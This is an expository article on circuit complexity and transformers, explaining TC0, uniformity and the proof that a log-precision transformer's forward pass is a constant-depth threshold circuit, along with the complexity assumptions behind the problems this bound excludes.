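# Transformers inside uniform TC0: what the theorems prove, and whether one forward pass can compute a pseudorandom function

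## Circuits, uniformity and the transformer as a mathematical object

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers and produces either a yes-or-no answer or the next token of a text. One such run, with no generated token fed back in, is called a forward pass. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the input, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. The same is true of Boolean circuits of constant depth, which complexity theorists have studied since the early 1980s. From about 2020, several groups proved theorems relating transformers to these circuits. The best known show that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with gates that can count, can compute whatever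 a forward pass computes. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits solve.

The theorems that place every transformer inside TC0 are upper bounds, so they can only show that some functions are out of reach. Showing that a single forward pass can compute a pseudorandom function requires a lower bound, a proof that some transformer does compute such a function. A pseudorandom function is a keyed function that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one by querying it.

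### Circuits and circuit families

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. It takes input bits x₁, …, xₙ, each gate combines the bits on its incoming wires into a single new bit, and one gate outputs the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the circuit would need if every gate worked as soon as its inputs were ready. A gate's fan-in is the number of wires that enter it. If every gate has fan-in two, an output that depends on all n bits needs depth of at least log₂ n, so constant depth is of interest only when fan-in is unbounded.

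A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, while an ordinary program accepts inputs of any length. Theorists therefore use a circuit family, a sequence C₁, C₂, C₃, … in which Cₙ handles inputs of length n. A language is a set of bit strings, such as all strings with more ones than zeros. A family recognises a language if, for every string x, the circuit for x's length outputs 1 exactly when x is in the language. A family has polynomial size if some fixed power of n bounds the number of gates in Cₙ, and constant depth if a single number bounds the depth of every circuit in the family.

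AC0 is the class of languages that circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise using AND, OR and NOT gates of unlimited fan-in. TC0 has the same limits on size and depth but allows more kinds of gate. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) defines it using threshold gates. The gate θ≤k outputs 1 if at most k of its input bits are ones, and θ≥k outputs 1 if at least k of them are. For example, 110011 contains four ones, so θ≤3(110011) = 0 and θ≥3(110011) = 1.

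AND, OR and NOT gates are special cases of threshold gates. An AND of m bits is θ≥m, an OR is θ≥1, and a NOT is θ≤0 on a single bit, so every AC0 circuit is also a TC0 circuit. Some papers, such as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), instead use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are ones. The class stays the same because constant inputs can shift the halfway mark. For example, a majority gate can test whether at least two of six bits are ones if it has three extra inputs that are always 1. It then outputs 1 when at least five of its nine inputs are ones, which happens exactly when at least two of the original six are.

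### Why counting makes a difference

A threshold circuit can compute majority with one gate. On six bits the gate is θ≥4, which outputs 1 on 110011. Parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd, takes a circuit of depth three at every input length n, with about 3n/2 gates. For each odd k up to n, an AND gate combines θ≥k and θ≤k to test whether there are exactly k ones, and an OR gate combines all these tests. On 110011, the tests for one and three fail because there are too many ones, and the test for five fails because there are too few, so the OR gate outputs 0, which is correct for an even count.

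No AC0 family can do either. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved this for parity in the early 1980s, as did Ajtai independently. The standard proof, called random restriction, fixes most of the input bits at random and leaves the others free. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes constant, and an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1 and does the same. Gates with few inputs lose most of the bits they depended on. Repeating this layer by layer, with some care, reduces a small circuit of constant depth to a function of only a handful of the free bits. But whatever values the fixed bits take, parity reduces to the parity of the free bits or its negation, which depends on every free bit, so the circuit cannot have computed parity.

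Since parity is not in AC0, neither is majority. A majority gate with some inputs fixed to constants can act as any threshold gate, and threshold gates can compute parity in depth three, so an AC0 circuit for majority would yield one for parity.

Fixing most inputs of a majority gate at random, however, usually leaves a smaller threshold gate on the free bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that random restrictions fail against gates of this kind, whose output depends only on how many inputs are ones. They add that proving certain transformers cannot solve some problem would give new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits made of such gates, which would be a technical breakthrough. Theorists already have exponential lower bounds for AC0 and are still improving them. For general circuits, the aim is to show that some function in NP needs more than polynomial size, and the results "remain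 far from satisfactory" (*Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, 2026).

### Non-uniform and uniform families

So far, the circuit for length 11 need not resemble the circuit for length 10. A circuit family with no required connection between lengths is called non-uniform, and such a family can decide even some undecidable languages. For example, we can number all Turing machines 1, 2, 3, … and define a language that contains 1ⁿ, the string of n ones, exactly when machine n eventually halts on a blank tape. This language is unary (its strings use only one symbol), and it is undecidable because a program that decided it would solve the halting problem.

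Yet a very simple circuit family recognises it. If machine n halts, let Cₙ be the AND of all its inputs, which accepts only 1ⁿ. If machine n runs for ever, let Cₙ be a circuit that always outputs 0. For every n one of these two circuits is correct, and both are tiny, so the language lies in non-uniform AC0. But no algorithm can work out, for every n, which of the two to build. In effect the family comes with one extra bit of information for each input length, which theorists call advice.

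Merrill and Sabharwal use an undecidable language of this sort to explain why earlier limits on transformers were unsatisfactory. Those limits placed transformers in non-uniform AC0 or non-uniform TC0, depending on the type of attention. Both classes contain undecidable problems, so neither is contained in P or NP, and we learn little about how hard a problem is for ordinary algorithms from knowing that it belongs to one of them.

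The remedy is to require that a simple algorithm can construct the circuits. A family is L-uniform if a Turing machine, given the string 1ⁿ, can write out a description of Cₙ using only O(log n) cells of working memory. The read-only input tape and the write-only output tape do not count towards this limit. The description lists the gates in order, each with its type, its threshold and pointers to the earlier gates that feed it.

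A counter that runs up to n takes about log₂ n bits, so a machine with logarithmic memory can keep a fixed number of counters and pointers at once, but not a copy of the circuit. This is enough to produce circuits with a regular pattern, one gate at a time. The machine can produce the parity family above by looping over the odd values of k, writing two threshold gates and an AND for each, and ending with the OR. No such machine can produce the halting family, because anyone could then decide whether machine n halts by constructing Cₙ and evaluating it on 1ⁿ.

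*The Parallelism Tradeoff* uses a slightly more general definition, in which the machine reads 1ⁿ and writes a circuit for inputs of length I(n), where the function I depends on the application. The usual definition is the case I(n) = n. The general version is useful because the parts of a transformer take inputs that differ in length from the whole text. DLOGTIME-uniformity is a stricter condition, which requires that a machine can answer any question about a single gate in logarithmic time.

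### Where TC0 stands among the complexity classes

Uniform circuit families describe real algorithms, so it makes sense to line them up with classes defined by time and memory:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

NC1 is the class of languages with circuits of polynomial size, fan-in two and depth O(log n). L is the class of problems that a machine can solve in logarithmic working memory, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. The symbol ⊊ marks an inclusion known to be strict.

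Each of the last three inclusions has a short proof. A threshold gate adds up its input bits and compares the total with k. Gates of fan-in two can turn three numbers into two with the same sum, in constant depth, by writing the digit-by-digit sums in one number and the carries in the other. After O(log n) such rounds only two numbers are left, which can be added in the ordinary way and the result compared with k. A constant number of threshold layers therefore needs only O(log n) depth, which puts the circuit in NC1. A machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate an NC1 circuit by working backwards from the output, since it can record the path to its current gate with one bit per level. A machine with O(log n) bits of memory has only polynomially many possible states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one, so it must halt within polynomial time.

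Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Nobody has ruled out that TC0 and P are the same class, which is why so many negative results about transformers are conditional. If L-uniform TC0 is smaller than P, then by Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound a forward pass cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly for all sizes, nor decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates a given string. If it is smaller than NP, a forward pass cannot decide satisfiability either. Allender proved in 1999, without any such assumption, that the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign, lies outside DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, which is a narrower class. It is also known unconditionally that every problem in L-uniform TC0 is at most as hard as checking whether a path joins two points of an undirected graph, because that problem is complete for L.

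As of early December 2026, TC0 ≠ NC1 was still a conjecture. The date matters because AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory that autumn, and several of the new results are close enough to this question to cause confusion. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) also treated the inequality as a conjecture in October.

One concerns L, a class in the chain. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists, among the proofs that OpenAI released on 6 October, a proof that L = RL = BPL, where RL and BPL are versions of L whose machines may toss coins. This full derandomisation of logarithmic space means that coin tosses add nothing to L, but it does not settle whether L is larger than NC1, or NC1 larger than TC0.

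Another is the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic published in November. Algebraic circuits add and multiply polynomials, whereas Boolean circuits combine bits. The theorem shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size at least 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which is more than any polynomial. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the Boolean counterpart, which would be that counting problems as hard as the permanent have no polynomial-size circuits of depth O((log n)²). The algebraic theorem does not imply this, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. Proving the counterpart would still not separate TC0 from NC1, because it would put the permanent outside both.

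A third result does concern ordinary Boolean circuits. OpenAI's paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication contains a lower bound for Element Distinctness, the problem of checking that no two entries in a list are equal. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) extends the bound to circuits of fan-in two, with a computer-checked proof. On n input bits, these circuits need at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some η above zero. Proving a lower bound that grows faster than n had long been a barrier for general circuits. However, a small circuit can solve Element Distinctness by comparing each pair of entries bit by bit, taking the OR of the differences, and then taking the AND over all pairs. The audit includes such a circuit with at most 4n² gates, and with unlimited fan-in its depth is constant. Element Distinctness is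 therefore in AC0, at the bottom of the chain, so no lower bound on its circuit size can separate TC0 from NC1.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reviewed that week's results, which did not include a separation of TC0 from NC1, and wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt near. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) argues the opposite, saying that nobody has a good approach to the problem. A proof of P ≠ NP would make the limit on satisfiability above unconditional, because L-uniform TC0 lies inside P and so could not equal NP. Whether TC0 equals NC1 would remain a separate problem.

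### One forward pass as a formal object

To compare a transformer with circuits one has to say exactly what it computes. The definition below follows Kolaitis and Sengupta, with small changes of notation. The input is a string of n tokens w₁, …, wₙ from a finite alphabet. The network first turns each token into a vector of d numbers:

xᵢ = WE(wᵢ) + PE(i)

Here WE, the word embedding, is a table with one vector for each symbol of the alphabet, and PE, the positional encoding, is a vector that depends only on the position i. Without PE, a network in which every position can attend to every other could not distinguish two inputs that differ only in the order of their earlier tokens.

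Each layer then has two steps. The first is attention, the only step in which information moves between positions. An attention head has three matrices, Q, K and V, which it applies to every vector to get a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. The score of position j for position i is the inner product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their length r:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √r

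The head converts the n scores for position i into n positive weights that add up to 1. The standard rule is softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

(Theorists also study simpler rules that put all the weight on a single highest-scoring position or split it evenly among the positions tied for the highest score.) The head's result at position i is the weighted sum αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ, which an output matrix maps back to length d. A layer may have several heads, and it adds all their results to xᵢ to get a new vector yᵢ.

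The second step is the feedforward network, which treats each position separately:

ff(y) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁y + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are the same at every position. The layer adds ff(yᵢ) to yᵢ and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own matrices. After the last layer, the network computes z = u · xₙ + b from the vector xₙ at the final position and converts z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It accepts the string if p is at least 1/2, or equivalently if z is at least zero.

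A transformer with one layer and one head can accept exactly the bit strings in which at least half the bits are ones. Q and K are zero, so all scores are zero and every position gets the weight 1/n. V maps the token 1 to the number 1 and the token 0 to the number 0, so the weighted sum is the fraction of ones in the input, which for 110011 is 4/6. The feedforward step adds nothing, and the output step subtracts 1/2. This gives z = 1/6 and p ≈ 0.54, so the network accepts. Altabaa and colleagues describe the same device, a head with zero queries and keys, as the basic counting operation of one formal model of transformers. No AC0 family can solve this problem, so a transformer whose attention averages over the whole input can compute functions outside AC0, provided its numbers are precise enough to hold the average.

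A transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string, at all lengths. A network that is right on 99.9% of strings does not recognise the language, and neither does one that fails only on strings longer than a million tokens. The definition uses a yes-or-no output, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that their results carry over to a choice among many classes, which includes next-token prediction. The formal setup excludes a second run that reads the first run's output. It therefore doesn't cover chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. Given enough steps, such models can carry out any computation.

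Two other details vary between papers. In models that generate text, a position may read only itself and earlier positions, so the definition sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity. Real transformers also rescale their vectors between steps, an operation called layer normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out of their definition but warn that it can drastically change the network's power, depending on how one models it.

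A statement about "all n" is meaningful only when it is clear what may change with n. A transformer accepts strings of any length, much as a finite automaton does, so the length n is not one of its parameters. The other quantities behave as follows.

| Quantity | As the input length n grows |
|---|---|
| Number of layers | Constant |
| Number of attention heads per layer | Constant |
| Vector length d, key length r, width of the feedforward step | May grow with n in theory; often constant in practice |
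| Bits per number (precision) | May grow with n; many theorems assume O(log n) |
| Generated tokens fed back as input | None |

Constant-depth circuits are the natural comparison because the number of layers is fixed. The theorems differ most in the precision they assume. A number with O(log n) bits can encode any position in the input, or a fraction such as the 1/n in the majority example. But if d is constant, a vector holds only O(log n) bits, far fewer than the n tokens of a long input, so no single position can store the text and the network has to spread the work over all of them. With a constant number of bits, the weight 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof by Chiang, Cholak and Pillay that transformers with constant precision cannot recognise some languages in TC0, so for those transformers TC0 is an upper bound but not a tight one.

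## The proof that a log-precision transformer is a constant-depth threshold circuit

A string of c log n bits has only n^c possible values (all logarithms here are to base 2), and for a fixed c that number grows polynomially with n. The proof in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* builds on this count. If everything a network stores at one position fits into so few bits, a circuit can carry out each step at that position with a table that lists the result for every possible value. The sum over all n positions inside attention is too large for a table, and it is the only step that needs threshold gates. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a transformer with d layers and c log n bits of precision has an equivalent threshold circuit of polynomial size and of depth

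3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d

where d⊕ is the depth, the same for every n, of a circuit that adds n floating-point numbers.

### What p bits of precision means

The proof builds on the notion of a p-precision function, which takes a fixed number of bit strings, each at most p bits long, and returns a string of at most p bits. A Turing machine must also be able to compute the function within p cells of working memory. This limit excludes functions that have short inputs and outputs but require high-precision calculations in between.

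An attention head consists of a p-precision similarity function s, which takes two hidden vectors and returns a number. Writing hⱼ for the hidden vector at position j, the head computes at position i

aᵢ = ⊕ⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ, with Zᵢ = ⊕ⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where ⊕ⱼ is a rounded floating-point sum over all positions j from 1 to n. Softmax attention is the case in which s is the exponential of the score, so that dividing by Zᵢ turns the exponentials into weights. The value matrix V has disappeared from the formula because it is linear: multiplying the weighted sum by V gives the same vector as weighting the products Vhⱼ and then adding them.

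A layer with k heads computes the next hidden vector at position i as f(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₖ, hᵢ), where f is a p-precision function. It includes everything that happens at a single position, namely the value matrices, the feedforward network, layer normalisation and the residual connection. Before the first layer, a p-precision function φ turns each token and its position into the initial vector.

Each hidden vector is a single string of p bits, so p limits the total size of all its coordinates. A vector of 64 numbers with 16 bits each needs p = 1,024, although the network's precision would usually be called 16 bits. If p is c log n, the vector can have at most c log n coordinates, even if each is a single bit, so the theorem does not cover a network whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text.

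But the definition allows s and f to be any functions with short inputs and outputs that a machine can compute in little memory. The function s need not be a product of queries and keys, and f need not be a feedforward network. A real feedforward network qualifies, because a machine can do arithmetic on numbers of O(log n) bits in O(log n) memory. So the proof works for softmax attention and for any other rule that compares positions in pairs. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), Chiang, Cholak and Pillay's paper on constant precision, acknowledges that Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers a much more general class of networks than its own.

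### The look-up lemma

Let f be any function from bit strings to strings of m bits. By the lemma, a depth-3 circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute f on inputs of c log n bits using at most n^c + c log n + m gates.

The circuit is a lookup table built from gates. A NOT gate on each input bit supplies its negation. For each of the 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, an AND gate tests whether the actual input matches it. The gate for 101, for example, takes the first bit, the negated second bit, and the third bit. Exactly one of these AND gates outputs 1. Each of the m output bits is computed by an OR gate, which takes the outputs of the AND gates for the inputs on which that bit of f is 1.

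For n = 8 and c = 1, the input has three bits. Suppose f outputs the number of ones as a two-bit number. The circuit has eight AND gates (one per input pattern), three NOT gates and two OR gates, so 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 gates in total. The OR gate for the higher bit takes the outputs of the AND gates for 011, 101, 110 and 111, and the OR gate for the lower bit takes those for 001, 010, 100 and 111.

Hao, Angluin and Frank proved the lemma for functions with one output bit. Merrill and Sabharwal let all m output bits share the same AND gates, which avoids building m separate tables.

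The lemma holds for every function f, even one that no algorithm can compute, because the table for each input length is finite. No AC0 family can multiply two n-bit numbers, but two numbers of c log n bits have only n^(2c) possible pairs of values, so by the lemma a table of that size multiplies them in depth 3 without threshold gates.

### Adding n floating-point numbers

A lookup table cannot compute the sum over positions. Its input would be n strings of c log n bits each, so it would need n^(cn) entries, which is more than any polynomial in n.

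A cleverer circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates wouldn't work either, because no AC0 family can add n floating-point numbers that each have enough digits to represent n exactly. If one could, we could give it n input bits as the numbers 0 and 1, then use one more small table to compare the total with n/2. This would compute majority, which no AC0 family can do.

Merrill and Sabharwal write a p-bit floating-point number as m · 2^e, using half the bits for the mantissa m, a signed integer, and the other half for the signed exponent e. An exact sum may not fit this format. For example, 2^r and 1 both have short mantissas, but the mantissa of 2^r + 1 needs r + 1 binary digits. The paper therefore defines the rounded sum by converting every number to an integer, adding the integers exactly, and converting the total back to a floating-point number.

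Multiplying every number by the same sufficiently large power of two makes all the exponents nonnegative, which turns the numbers into integers. An exponent with p/2 bits can take about 2^(p/2) values, which is n^(c/2) when p = c log n. The resulting integers have at most about (c/2) log n + 2n^(c/2) bits, which is much longer than the original numbers but still polynomial in n. Since each conversion takes only c log n bits as input, the look-up lemma provides a depth-3 circuit for each number.

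Merrill and Sabharwal compute the exact sum using the classical result that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can add n integers of polynomial length. One way to build such a circuit starts by writing the integers under one another and dividing the columns into blocks of ℓ = ⌈log n⌉ adjacent columns. Each integer's piece of a block is less than 2^ℓ, so the n pieces add up to less than n · 2^ℓ, which fits into 2ℓ bits. In decimal, a hundred numbers divided into two-digit blocks have block sums below 10,000, so each sum extends no further than the next block.

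A threshold gate can compare a block's sum with any number k if each bit from the column worth 2^t connects to the gate through 2^t wires, so that it counts 2^t times. No gate needs more than about 2n² wires. For each possible k, an AND gate combines the tests "at least k" and "at most k", as in the circuit for parity, and OR gates produce the binary digits of the sum.

Each sum reaches only into the next block, so the sums of the even-numbered blocks do not overlap, and written side by side they form one long integer. The sums of the odd-numbered blocks form another. This reduces n integers to two. To add these, the circuit computes the carries. A carry enters a column exactly when both integers have a 1 in some lower column and every column in between contains at least one 1. AND and OR gates can test this for all columns at once in constant depth. If some of the original numbers are negative,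 the circuit adds the positive and negative ones separately and subtracts one total from the other.

The last step is to truncate the total. The circuit finds the leading 1, keeps as many digits from there as the mantissa can hold, and sets the exponent to account for the digits it drops. A lookup table on the whole total would be too large, so the circuit tests every place in parallel for a 1 with only 0s above it, which takes constant depth. If the total exceeds the largest number in the format, the circuit returns the largest mantissa with the largest exponent. Merrill and Sabharwal show that truncation changes a number by a factor of at most 1 ± 2^(−p/2+2), so with p = c log n the relative error is at most 4/n^(c/2).

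A sum can depend on whether the machine truncates after each addition or only at the end. Suppose a format's mantissa holds a sign and three binary digits, and we start with 64 and add sixteen ones. The exact total is 80, or 1010000 in binary, which the format can represent as 5 · 2⁴. If the machine truncates after each addition, 64 + 1 = 65 becomes 64 again every time, so the total stays at 64. The theorem assumes that the sum is computed exactly and then truncated. Chiang (2024) makes the same choice in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, but notes that Li and colleagues argue for rounding after every addition.

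### From one layer to the whole network

We build the circuit from the bottom up. To compute the initial vectors, each position i needs a table for φ, whose input is the token and the constant i. These tables work in parallel and have depth 3.

Suppose each layer has k heads and the circuit has computed all n hidden vectors of one layer. The circuit then computes the next layer's vectors in the following five stages.

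| Stage | What the circuit uses | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity s(hᵢ, hⱼ), for every pair of positions and every head | Tables with n^(2c) entries | 3 |
| Normalising sum Zᵢ | Addition circuits | d⊕ |
| Weighted vector (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ | Tables with n^(3c) entries | 3 |
| Head output aᵢ | Addition circuits | d⊕ |
| New hidden vector f(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₖ, hᵢ) | Tables with n^((k+1)c) entries | 3 |

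Each exponent is the number of strings of c log n bits that enter the corresponding table. A similarity depends on two hidden vectors. A weighted vector depends on a similarity, a normalising sum and a hidden vector, and one table performs both the division and the multiplication. The function f takes k head outputs and the old vector. If the model attends only to earlier positions, the circuit omits later positions from both sums.

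The five depths add up to 9 + 2d⊕ per layer. The initial tables add 3, so a transformer with d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. The last layer's function f can output the yes-or-no answer as one of its bits, so the answer needs no extra depth. A network of 100 layers has depth 903 + 200d⊕, regardless of input length.

The circuit's size stays polynomial because it contains a polynomial number of parts, each of polynomial size. Each layer has kn² similarity tables, kn² tables for weighted vectors, n tables for f and 2kn addition circuits. Apart from the addition circuits, the number of gates grows roughly like the larger of n^(3c+2) and n^((k+1)c+1). The precision constant c and the number of heads k appear in these exponents but don't affect the depth, which increases only with the number of layers.

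This is Merrill and Sabharwal's Theorem 1, which places the transformer in non-uniform TC0. The proof does not use the requirement that s, f and φ be computable in little memory.

### A machine that prints the circuit

Theorem 2, the uniform version, has the same circuit and depth formula. It also establishes that the circuits are L-uniform, which means that a machine with O(log n) cells of memory can print them. Such a machine cannot store even one of the tables, since a table has n^c entries.

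The machine can recompute each entry of the table for f when it needs it, so it doesn't have to store the table. To print the look-up circuit for f, it first prints the input bits and their negations. It then counts through the input patterns x from 000…0 to 111…1, and for each x it prints an AND gate with pointers to the bits that are 1 in x and to the negations of the others. For each output bit, it prints an OR gate and counts through the patterns again. At each x it computes f(x), and if that output bit is 1, it adds a pointer from the OR gate to the AND gate for x. The counter takes c log n bits of memory, the index of the output bit takes log m more, and the machine can reuse the memory in which it computes f(x).

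This step depends on the memory limit in the definition of a p-precision function, because the machine that fills in the table must calculate f in logarithmic memory. Without the limit, f could encode the answers to the halting problem, and no machine could print the circuits.

The remaining difficulty is that when the machine prints an addition circuit, it must write down the addresses of the gates whose outputs the circuit adds. Those gates belong to n tables that it printed earlier, and it doesn't have enough memory to store where each one ended. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by adding unused gates until all tables of the same kind have the same size z, with the output at the end. If the machine prints the tables in order of position and, within each position, in order of head, the table for position j and head h ends z · ((j − 1)k + h) gates after the starting point. With k = 2 heads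 and z = 1,000, the table for position 5 and head 1 ends 9,000 gates after the starting point. The machine can compute this address by multiplying and adding a few O(log n)-bit numbers.

To print the whole circuit, the machine loops over the layers, the positions i in each layer, and the heads and positions j for each i, using a fixed number of counters. The circuits for adding integers also follow a regular pattern that a machine with logarithmic memory can print. Any log-precision transformer therefore lies in L-uniform TC0.

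### How large the circuit is

The size of the constant c does not affect the theorem's conclusion, but c is enormous for any network of realistic size. Suppose a hypothetical network has hidden vectors of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits in total, and a context of n = 2^20 tokens, about a million. Then log n is 20, and setting c log n equal to 160,000 gives c = 8,000. A table with one entry for each possible hidden vector has n^8000 = 2^160,000 entries, a number with more than 48,000 digits. The similarity table has an entry for each pair of vectors, so its size is the square of that.

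The bound n^8000 is polynomial only in the sense that the exponent stays fixed as n grows. The theorem covers networks at different context lengths with c fixed at 8,000, so each doubling of the context allows the hidden vector another 8,000 bits, up to 168,000 bits at 2^21 tokens. It also covers a network whose vectors always have 160,000 bits, because c log n exceeds any constant once n is large enough. That network's tables have a fixed size of at least 2^160,000, and a longer text requires more tables and larger addition circuits.

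At ordinary text lengths, the theorem restricts such a network very little. Merrill and Sabharwal take 30,000 as a typical number of different tokens, so each token takes about 15 bits to store, and a single hidden vector of 160,000 bits can hold a complete input of more than 10,000 tokens. The definition also allows f to be any function that a machine can compute in 160,000 cells of memory. The limits on the network arise because n tokens eventually need more than c log n bits. The theorem is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as texts grow without end and gives no length at which the network must begin to fail.

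Most of the size comes from the method of proof, because the look-up lemma ignores the fact that a real feedforward network multiplies and adds numbers. A table for multiplying two 16-bit numbers has 2^32 entries, about four billion, which is far fewer than 2^160,000. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) replaces the tables with arithmetic circuits. It uses p for the number of bits in each number, so a vector of w numbers has wp bits.

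To multiply by a matrix and add a fixed vector, the circuit computes all the products in parallel and then sums each row. Layer normalisation requires a mean, a subtraction, a square root and a division. Each of these operations has uniform threshold circuits of constant depth, though the result for division was a substantial theorem, proved by Hesse in 2001. The size of the arithmetic circuits is polynomial in the width of the vector, so doubling the width multiplies their size by a bounded factor, whereas it squares the size of a look-up table.

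Softmax also needs the exponential function, and Chiang details how to compute it. To compute exp(x), the circuit writes x as k · ln 2 + r, where k is an integer and r lies between 0 and ln 2. It then adds the first terms of the Taylor series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …, using a number of terms proportional to the number of bits of precision. Multiplying the sum by 2^k gives exp(x) and only changes the exponent of the floating-point number. Chiang's circuits also work for numbers with polynomially many bits, where the tables and the simple conversion to integers would become exponentially large.

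These arithmetic proofs are less general than the look-up argument, which covers every choice of s and f that fits in logarithmic memory. An arithmetic proof has to handle the network's operations one at a time, so a new kind of layer requires a new circuit. Both methods show that log-precision transformers have threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, but they differ greatly in how informative their size bounds are about a network one could build.

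### What the bound excludes

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it by a simple translation. If a forward pass could solve a complete problem, the whole class would lie inside TC0. Each exclusion below, except those in the last two rows, therefore depends on TC0 being different from some larger class.

| Problem | Complete for | A forward pass cannot solve it if |
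|---|---|---|
| Finding the value of a Boolean formula made of constants | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding x with no negative entries such that Ax = b | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability of Horn clauses (simple if-then rules) | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability of arbitrary Boolean formulas | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent | #P, the class of counting problems | No assumption needed |
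| Planning with true-or-false conditions | PSPACE, the problems solvable in polynomial memory | No assumption needed |

Merrill and Sabharwal state the linear problem without the condition on negative entries, but only the version with the condition is P-complete. Circuits of depth O((log n)²) can solve ordinary linear systems, so TC0 ≠ P is not enough to exclude those. The stronger assumption TC0 ≠ L is enough, because two points of an undirected graph are connected exactly when a system of linear equations for sending one unit of flow between them has a solution. Excluding the permanent needs no assumption, because the logic paper places log-precision transformers in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, where Allender's theorem applies. Excluding planning needs none either, because L is provably smaller than PSPACE. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues,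 2026) applies the bound to a new problem, showing that if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can always find, in one step, the end of a chain of directed edges when the input also contains a second chain. All these results exclude exact solutions for sufficiently large n. Merrill and Sabharwal note that they often extend to approximate solutions when approximation has also been proved hard.

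## How strictly the circuits and the transformers must be constructible

In this literature, "uniform" has different meanings for circuits and transformers. A circuit family that simulates a transformer is uniform if a simple algorithm can construct it. Uniformity for transformers limits how the network may change with the length of its input. The two conditions are linked because an algorithm that constructs the circuits must also be able to produce the network's weights.

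Successive papers proved bounds with stricter uniformity conditions on the circuits. In 2022 Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith placed transformers with averaging hard attention, in which each head takes the plain average of the positions tied for the highest score, in non-uniform TC0. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* placed log-precision transformers in L-uniform TC0, where a machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit. Strobl (2023), in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, adapted that method to make the bound for averaging hard attention L-uniform too. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal obtained the strictest condition, DLOGTIME-uniformity, by replacing the machine that prints a whole circuit with one that answers queries about single gates.

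### Questions about a single gate

A circuit family is DLOGTIME-uniform if a Turing machine can do two things in O(log n) time. Given n and i in binary, it can find the type of gate i of Cₙ. Given n, i and j in binary, it can determine whether a wire runs from gate i to gate j and, if so, which of gate j's inputs it feeds. In a circuit of polynomial size, each gate number has O(log n) binary digits, so the machine has time to read n, i and j a fixed number of times, which is enough to compare, add or shift them.

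In a circuit that computes the AND of all its inputs, gates 0 to n − 1 can be the inputs and gate n the AND. The machine then finds the type of gate i by comparing i with n. A wire runs from gate i to gate j exactly when i < n and j = n, and that wire is input number i of the AND gate.

A machine with logarithmic memory has much more time, enough to try every possible divisor of n. It could therefore construct a family in which Cₙ is this AND gate if n is prime and a constant 0 otherwise. Trial division takes too long for a machine with O(log n) time. The language this family recognises, the strings of ones of prime length, is still in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. A different circuit can multiply all pairs of smaller numbers in parallel and check whether any product equals n, and its wiring follows the same pattern whether or not n is prime. Nobody has shown that every language in L-uniform TC0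 is also in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, though this would follow if DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 were equal to L.

### The transformer as a graph of components

Merrill and Sabharwal first describe the transformer as a graph whose nodes are whole components (embeddings, attention heads, feedforward steps and the output step) and whose edges carry their results. Every position has the same components in the same order. The paper calls each position's set of components a column, and its size does not depend on n.

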